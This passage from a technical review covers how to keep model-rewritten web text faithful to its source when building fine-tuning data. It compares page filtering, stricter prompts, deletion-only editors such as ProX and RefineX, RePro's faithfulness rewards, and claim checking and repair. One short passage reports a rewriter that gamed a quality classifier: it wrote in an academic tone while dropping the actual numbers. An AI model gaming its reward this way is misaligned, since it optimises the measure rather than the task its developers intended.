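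| Medical terms | 56.8 / 44.1 / 48.9 | 41.1 / 47.9 / 41.2 | 60.9 / 54.6 / 57.9 |

The paper's main result is that model-written text beat Wikipedia text by 4 to 33 points after the researchers removed the claims that Wikipedia didn't support (last column). Without this filter, the model's own text still did better in six of the nine cases, often by a wide margin, but Wikipedia text did clearly better for medical terms with Mistral and Llama-2. Replacing web answers with unfiltered distilled ones could therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on the subject.

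The researchers also filtered the Wikipedia text with a classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model takes a claim to be true. Training on the claims that passed raised accuracy by 6 to 30 points in the eight cases where the filter left anything to train on. The discarded claims also came from Wikipedia, so most were presumably true, and the result is strong evidence that training on unfamiliar facts lowers accuracy. When the researchers applied the same kind of filter to the models' own text, the retained claims tended to be less detailed, so part of the benefit may come from teaching the model to be vaguer.

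Results could be worse with ordinary web text, which is much less tidy than Wikipedia and probably less familiar to the models. The study also included no freely rewritten answers, and its models had already learned to chat before training on this data. Each model wrote its own training text, which minimizes unfamiliar claims. Answers distilled from a stronger model would contain fewer errors but more facts that the trained model had never learned.

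## What keeps a rewrite true to its source, and at what cost?

A developer can discard unsuitable pages before rewriting, restrict what the rewriter may do, or check its output afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested these safeguards on pretraining data, usually by training small models on the text and scoring them on standard tests. Those scores measure how useful the text is for training, but not how many facts the safeguard preserved. None of the experiments below compared chat models fine-tuned on web answers rewritten with and without a safeguard.

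### Rejecting pages that are too thin

No instruction could have made the Shazam rewrite faithful. The task was to write a press release, but the source was a single sentence, so the rewriter could complete the task only by inventing details. The pair needed a different question or should have been removed from the training data.

In Huang and colleagues' French medical pipeline, a language model checks whether each page has enough medical substance to support a rewrite. For navigation menus, site descriptions and pages without medical facts, the model returns an empty list instead of a rewriting plan. This step rejected roughly 27.5% of the documents in a run on about a million.

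If a page passes, the model lists the kinds of text that the page's facts could fill, such as a case report or a drug leaflet. The rewriter is then allowed to omit sections the page has no material for, or to abandon the assigned form. For web answers, the equivalent would be to choose a question the page can answer and let the rewriter leave part of it unanswered. Nguyen and colleagues' prompt doesn't offer the rewriter that option.

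The step requires one model call for every page, including those it rejects. To save some of these calls, Huang and colleagues added a pre-screen based on scores they already had. A page must score at least 1 out of 5 for educational quality, and medical terms must make up at least 1% of its characters. The pre-screen avoids 23.1% of the calls but loses 11% of the pages that the model would have accepted, or about 80,000 usable pages per million documents.

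The audit that found invented facts in 9.0% of the French rewrites covered only pages that had passed this step, and a recurring cause was thin pages that the step should have rejected. There was no comparison with rewrites made without the step, so we can't tell how many inventions it prevented. The step may also be too permissive. Huang and colleagues tell the model to ignore a page's tone and framing when it decides which forms the rewrite could take, so a blog about migraine treatment can become a clinical note. But clinical notes usually include the patient's age and examination findings, which the blog may not mention.

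For fine-tuning data, a developer could check more narrowly whether the page contains the answer to the invented question. This check would reject the request for a Shazam press release but accept a question about whether Apple had completed the purchase. It would probably also reject the San Jose pair, because the article contains little about why so few people ride the train. Discarding that article would waste about 35 claims, so it would be better to generate a new question and repeat the check.

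### Stricter instructions

The easiest way to restrict the rewriter is to give it stricter instructions about what not to do, but models often don't follow them. In *RefineX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) instructed Qwen2.5-72B to clean web pages only by deleting text, then counted the words in its output that weren't in the original. They found between 5.5 and 19.3 new words per 1,000 tokens, depending on the quality of the page. At the higher rate, an answer of 468 tokens would contain about nine new words. Some of these must be corrected spellings, so this isn't a count of invented facts.

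Reasoning before the rewrite doesn't guarantee that a model follows its instructions either. In an example from *RePro*, Qwen3-4B paraphrases the page of five facts about Gallipoli. Its written reasoning includes reminders to add no assumptions and to preserve the numbers, but the paraphrase gives "approximately 43,000 British" casualties where the page has 43,000 deaths.

In *RePro*, a longer prompt made little difference to model scores. The basic prompt already prohibited claims not found in the original text. The longer one also required the paraphrase to preserve all essential meaning and stay close to the original in layout and length. Models with 400 million parameters scored 0.1991 when trained on text from the longer prompt and 0.1985 when trained on text from the basic one, on the scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores measure how useful the text is for training,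 so the longer prompt may have prevented some errors without changing the scores.

Detailed instructions can also conflict. Huang and colleagues tell their rewriter to preserve "uncertainty markers" such as "suspected" and "possible", but also list "rhetorical hedges" among the filler to remove. A phrase like "it seems to me" could count as either. This may explain some of the cases where their rewrites state a guess as fact.

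For web answers, several changes to Nguyen and colleagues' prompt look worth trying:

- call the text a source instead of a draft;
- ask the rewriter to keep hedges and attributions;
- let it reply that the page doesn't contain the answer.

Nobody seems to have compared such a prompt with the original. A lower sampling temperature should also reduce the risk of miscopying a year, and it appears to have little effect on the trained model's performance. In *RePro*, lowering a prompted rewriter's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 changed the trained model's score only from 0.1985 to 0.1974.

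### Editors that can only delete

A developer can also limit the rewriter to edit commands instead of letting it write text freely. *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProX, in which a small model reads a page and outputs short commands to delete a range of lines, replace one string with another, or leave the passage as it is. A program then carries out the commands. Zhou and colleagues trained editors with as few as 0.3 billion parameters on commands that Llama-3 models had written for a sample of pages.

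ProX can add text as well as delete it, because its replacement command can insert any string. The command is meant for tidying up noisy text, but in principle it could also change a date. In practice, ProX adds very little text, and Bi and colleagues counted at most 0.32 new words per 1,000 tokens.

RefineX trains a small model to clean web pages only by deleting text. To create each training example, Qwen2.5-72B first cleans a page without that restriction. A program then finds the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that would turn the original into the cleaned version, and keeps only the deletions. Suppose the page reads "Home | Contact. The bridge opend in 1974" and the large model returns "The bridge opened in 1974". The program keeps the deletion of "Home | Contact" and discards the insertion of the missing "e". A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on about two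 million such examples learns to remove menus and leave misspellings unchanged.

RefineX therefore adds no new words, but it improves fewer pages. Bi and colleagues graded pages from 1 to 5 with DataMan, a small model that rates text quality. Full rewriting by the large model raised the grade of 68.8% of the pages that started at 2, compared with 42.2% for RefineX. Among pages that started at 4, the figures were 21.3% and 12.7%.

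Even a rewrite that only deletes words can turn a true sentence into a false one, for example by removing "not", "may" or "according to the seller". Bi and colleagues left very short deletions out of the training examples, which should make the model less likely to drop a single "not". A longer deletion can still remove a condition or date that the rest of the text depends on.

Models pretrained on the edited text do slightly better than those trained on raw pages. Models with 750 million parameters averaged 41.6% over ten tests when trained on raw text, 42.4% with ProX and 42.9% with RefineX. Bi and colleagues didn't train a model on the fully rewritten pages, so these figures don't show whether restricting the changes to edits lowers scores. *RePro* includes a more useful comparison, between models trained on good web pages alone and models trained on those pages plus an equal amount of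 edited or rewritten text.

| Text added to the web pages | 400 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0.354 |
| Edited by ProX | 0.196 | 0.357 |
| Rewritten by a prompted 70-billion model (ReWire) | 0.201 | 0.356 |
| Rewritten by a 1-billion model trained for faithfulness | 0.217 | 0.367 |

For the larger model, free rewriting by a 70-billion-parameter model was no more useful than light editing by a tiny model. The rewriter trained for faithfulness did better than both, so some rewording seems to help as long as it stays close to the source text.

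An editor like this would work less well for producing a chat model's answers. It could turn the Chicago text into a good answer by deleting the archive notice and the material about Haitink. But it couldn't move a sentence to the front or write a missing transition, so the San Jose text would still read like an article. The closest fine-tuning evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found that answers mostly extracted from the page achieved between a third and two thirds of the gain from their much freer method.

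### Rewarding faithfulness during training

A rewriter that writes freely can learn to stay close to the page if its training rewards this. *RePro* trains its rewriter with the reward

r = 3·[Q(x′) − Q(x)] + 1[B(x, x′) ≥ 0.65] + 1[S(x, x′) = 1] + 1[L(x′) ≤ 1.25·L(x)]

Here x is the page and x′ is the rewrite. Q is the DataMan grade, B is the BERTScore, and L is the length. S is 1 if a language model judges that the rewrite has kept the page's format, such as a bulleted list. Each 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

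Take a page of 400 tokens with a grade of 3, and four possible rewrites:

| Rewrite | Grade | BERTScore | Format kept | Tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 3 | 1.00 | Yes | 400 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Careful edit | 4 | 0.78 | Yes | 420 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Embellished essay | 5 | 0.55 | No | 700 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Faithful and well written | 5 | 0.75 | Yes | 430 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

During training, the rewriter produces eight versions of each page. The algorithm makes versions with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. If the four rewrites above were the whole group, the average reward would be 6. Training would make the last one more likely and the copy less likely, but it would treat the careful edit and the embellished essay alike.

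One extra point of quality thus counts as much as all three faithfulness conditions together. The method works only if the rewriter can produce text that is both faithful and well written, which it apparently can. The share of texts with a grade of 5 rose from 20% for the original pages to 60% for the rewrites. The rewrites had an average BERTScore of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a rewriter that was only prompted.

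The conditions are loose, however. A rewrite with a BERTScore of 0.66 gets the same reward as one with 0.95. The 0.65 threshold comes from looking at prompted rewrites, about two thirds of which reached it, not from testing which rewrites were accurate. The length condition lets a 400-token page grow by 100 tokens without penalty. A dropped "not" or a short invented clause would therefore rarely lower the reward, which is consistent with the small changes in the rewriter's version of the Gallipoli page.

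The quality measure matters too. When a simpler text classifier replaced DataMan, the rewriter learned to write in an academic tone that the classifier scored highly. Its version of the Gallipoli page refers to "a detailed account of the casualties" but gives no numbers.

*RePro* tests the rewards by training models with 400 million parameters on text from different versions of the same 4-billion-parameter rewriter.

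| Rewriter | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.1985 |
| Prompted, with the rewards described in the prompt | 0.1991 |
| Trained for quality without the faithfulness rewards | 0.1946 |
| Trained with all rewards | 0.2166 |

Training the rewriter for quality alone gave slightly worse results than not training it. The gap of 0.022 between the last two rows is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.00025 across three runs on different samples of plain web text, though the rewriter was trained only once for each row. The experiment also removes all three faithfulness conditions together, and two of them concern format and length, so part of the gain could come from more varied layouts rather than more accurate facts.

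Yu and Xiong found a similar effect when web text was scarce. They pretrained a 400-million-parameter model with only a tenth of the text that a model of its size would ideally have. Repeating this text until the model stopped improving gave an average of 46.75% over nine tests. A model with enough fresh text to avoid repetition reached 51.21%. Adding rewritten versions of the scarce text gave 50.27%, so rewriting recovered

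(50.27 − 46.75) / (51.21 − 46.75) = 79%

of the gap. Without the faithfulness reward, the average was 48.49% and the recovered share only 39%. The quality reward was even more important, since removing it reduced the share to 26%.

Here too, the lost points don't look like a simple loss of factual knowledge. Without the faithfulness reward, the model did slightly better on two of the three tests that Yu and Xiong count as world knowledge. About two fifths of the total drop came from one common-sense test.

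Faithfulness therefore seems to have involved no trade-off in these experiments, because the more faithful text was also more useful. That may not hold for fine-tuning, where a web page has to become an answer and rewarding the rewriter for keeping the page's format would work against the task. Even a good answer might have a low BERTScore if it omitted most of a long page. Yu and Xiong faced the same problem when they turned pages into questions and answers. They replaced the three conditions with a check, run by a small judge model, of whether the page supports the answer. This check seems a better starting point for fine-tuning data.

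Most of the savings in computing would also disappear with a small dataset. Training the 1-billion-parameter rewriter took 29 hours on one H100 chip, and rewriting 72 billion tokens took another 698. ReWire's 70-billion-parameter model would need 63,360 hours for the same text. But Nguyen and colleagues' largest dataset had only about 26 million tokens of web text. At the same rates, the large model could rewrite all of it in about 23 hours, less than it takes to train the small one. For a dataset of that size, the reason to train a rewriter would be better fidelity, and the main work would be designing a reward that detects the errors that matter.

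### Checking and repairing claims

A program can compare each claim in a finished rewrite with the source page. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what to do with the claims that fail this check. They used answers that models had written from retrieved documents. Like a rewritten web page, each answer should follow from a known source. People had already marked the unsupported passages in these answers, so the researchers could also test the checking program.

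A trained detector picked out 916 suspicious answers, and a program split them into 7,926 claims. Qwen2.5-32B then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. For the 3,014 claims below 50%, Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three treatments:

- **Removal:** delete the claim.
- **Source excerpt:** replace the claim with the most similar passage from the source, or delete it if the passage fails a check.
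- **Rewriting:** have a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the claim, and fall back on an excerpt or deletion if the new version fails.

The check rejected any replacement containing a number, date or name absent from the source, and Qwen2.5-32B also had to accept the new wording. One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Removing the claim lost both details, while the other two treatments kept the prison term and dropped the date.

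| Treatment | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain hallucinations, Qwen | Answers judged to contain hallucinations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Removal | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Source excerpt | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Nobody checked the repaired claims by hand, so it is unknown whether they were correct. One of the printed repairs shows that passing the check isn't enough. The original claim described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual. The replacement, "the menu is too scattered and overwhelming", is copied from the source and so is faithful to it, but it describes the menu rather than the ambiance.

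The judges' percentages are also unreliable. Among answers in which people had found nothing wrong, Qwen still flagged hallucinations in 74.4%, Llama in 78.4%, and a third judge, Gemma, in 97.7%. The judges gave the same ranking, with removal reducing hallucinations most and rewriting least, but the reductions they measured differed by up to a factor of nine.

The human markings allow a better estimate of what removal achieves. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to the marked text:

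| | Flagged by the checker | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 1,035 | 171 | 1,206 |
| Supported | 1,549 | 4,166 | 5,715 |

Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 17.4% to 3.9% (171 of the 4,337 remaining claims). It would also delete 27% of the supported claims, which is three supported claims for every two unsupported ones. The checker flagged claims so readily that removal or repair changed 83.5% of the answers in which people had found no errors.

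A developer of training data, unlike a search assistant, can also discard the whole example when a claim is flagged. This checker raises too many false alarms for that to work. If it wrongly flags 27% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, a perfectly faithful rewrite with 20 claims has a 0.73²⁰ chance of passing, or about 1 in 540. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would discard 18% of such rewrites. A stronger model from 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes than the two-year-old Qwen2.5-32B, but a developer should measure its false-alarm rate on a hand-checked sample before relying on it. A developer could also avoid discarding the page by generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the fewest flagged claims.

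Claim checking of this kind does not detect omissions, and removing claims creates more of them. A key-point check like the one in *RePro* would detect them, but for a web answer it would also have to separate the points that matter from material the rewrite should leave out, such as the tag archive.

### When the page itself is wrong

All these safeguards compare the rewrite with the page, so they protect the page's mistakes along with its facts. In the earlier example, the page gives spiders six legs and the rewriter corrects the number to eight. An editor limited to deletions couldn't make that correction, though it could remove the sentence. The correction would barely change the BERTScore. A claim checker given only the page should flag the correct number as unsupported. Removing the flagged claim would then delete a true statement, and repairing it with an excerpt from the page would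 restore the error.

This is a fair objection to strict fidelity, and it probably matters more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Bi and colleagues leave spelling errors in the text because they expect the volume of pretraining data to offset them. An isolated factual error might be offset in the same way if many other pages contain the correct version. But a fine-tuning set may include only one answer on a subject, so nothing else in the set would offset a mistake in that answer.

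Letting the rewriter correct the page from memory works for well-known facts, such as the number of legs a spider has, because any capable model can recall them. It is much riskier for obscure facts. If Llama-2-70B-chat had relied on its memory instead of the Chicago page, it would have replaced the correct year of the tour with a wrong one.

A more cautious developer could discard a pair when the model's own answer disagrees with the page, much as *HSS-Synth* does to find mismatched questions. This would remove the spider page but also the Chicago page, leaving mostly facts the model already knew. Given the evidence on unfamiliar facts, that might make the trained model less likely to guess, but it would defeat much of the purpose of using web pages.

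Checking the page against other sources avoids relying on the model's memory. ReAlign, for example, gives its rewriter search results. For the San Jose article, a search could have shown that the Berryessa station had since opened and that the light rail network extended well beyond downtown. The rewriter could then have updated the article's outdated claim about the station and corrected its own addition about light rail.

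Search results can be unreliable too. Websites copy from one another, so five pages that agree may all be repeating one mistake. Sources can also disagree with no sign of which is right, as with the date of the Bruckner recording.

A reference work also leaves out many true claims, and it is most likely to lack the obscure details that make a web page worth using. When Becker and colleagues checked their training answers against Wikipedia, the trained model became more accurate, but its biographies contained over a quarter fewer supported claims.

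It therefore seems sensible to treat claims that another source contradicts differently from claims that no other source mentions. The rewriter could keep the unmentioned claims and correct the contradicted ones only when a reliable source supports the correction. Any later claim check would then need that source as well as the original page, or it would undo the correction.

If the evidence is unclear, the rewriter can say where the claim comes from. "According to an article from 2012, fewer than 1% of residents use the light rail" remains true even if the figure has since changed or the article was wrong. The attribution adds only a few words, but it makes the answer sound less like the direct expert answer that Nguyen and colleagues requested.

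### Which safeguard prevents which loss

The safeguards work at different points, so a developer can combine them. The table lists the main loss each one prevents, what it fails to prevent, and what it requires.

| Safeguard | Mainly prevents | Leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting thin pages | Additions that make up for missing content | Additions that the required form invites; alterations; omissions | A model call per page; some usable pages |
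| Stricter prompt and lower temperature | Some additions and copying errors | Many of both, because models don't reliably comply | Very little |
| Deletion-only editing | Added or replaced wording | Lost conditions, dates and hedges; the page's own errors | Less polished and less direct answers |
| Rewards for faithfulness | Large departures from the page | Small additions and alterations; the page's own errors | Designing the rewards and training a rewriter |
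| Removing flagged claims | Most additions and alterations | Existing omissions, plus new ones; the page's own errors | 27% of supported claims in one test |
| Repairing flagged claims | Additions and alterations, with fewer new omissions | More unsupported claims than removal; replacements that miss the point | Further model calls and checks |
| Checking against other sources | Errors on the page and outdated claims | Errors that the sources share; claims that no other source covers | Searches; true claims, if the checker rejects whatever it can't find |
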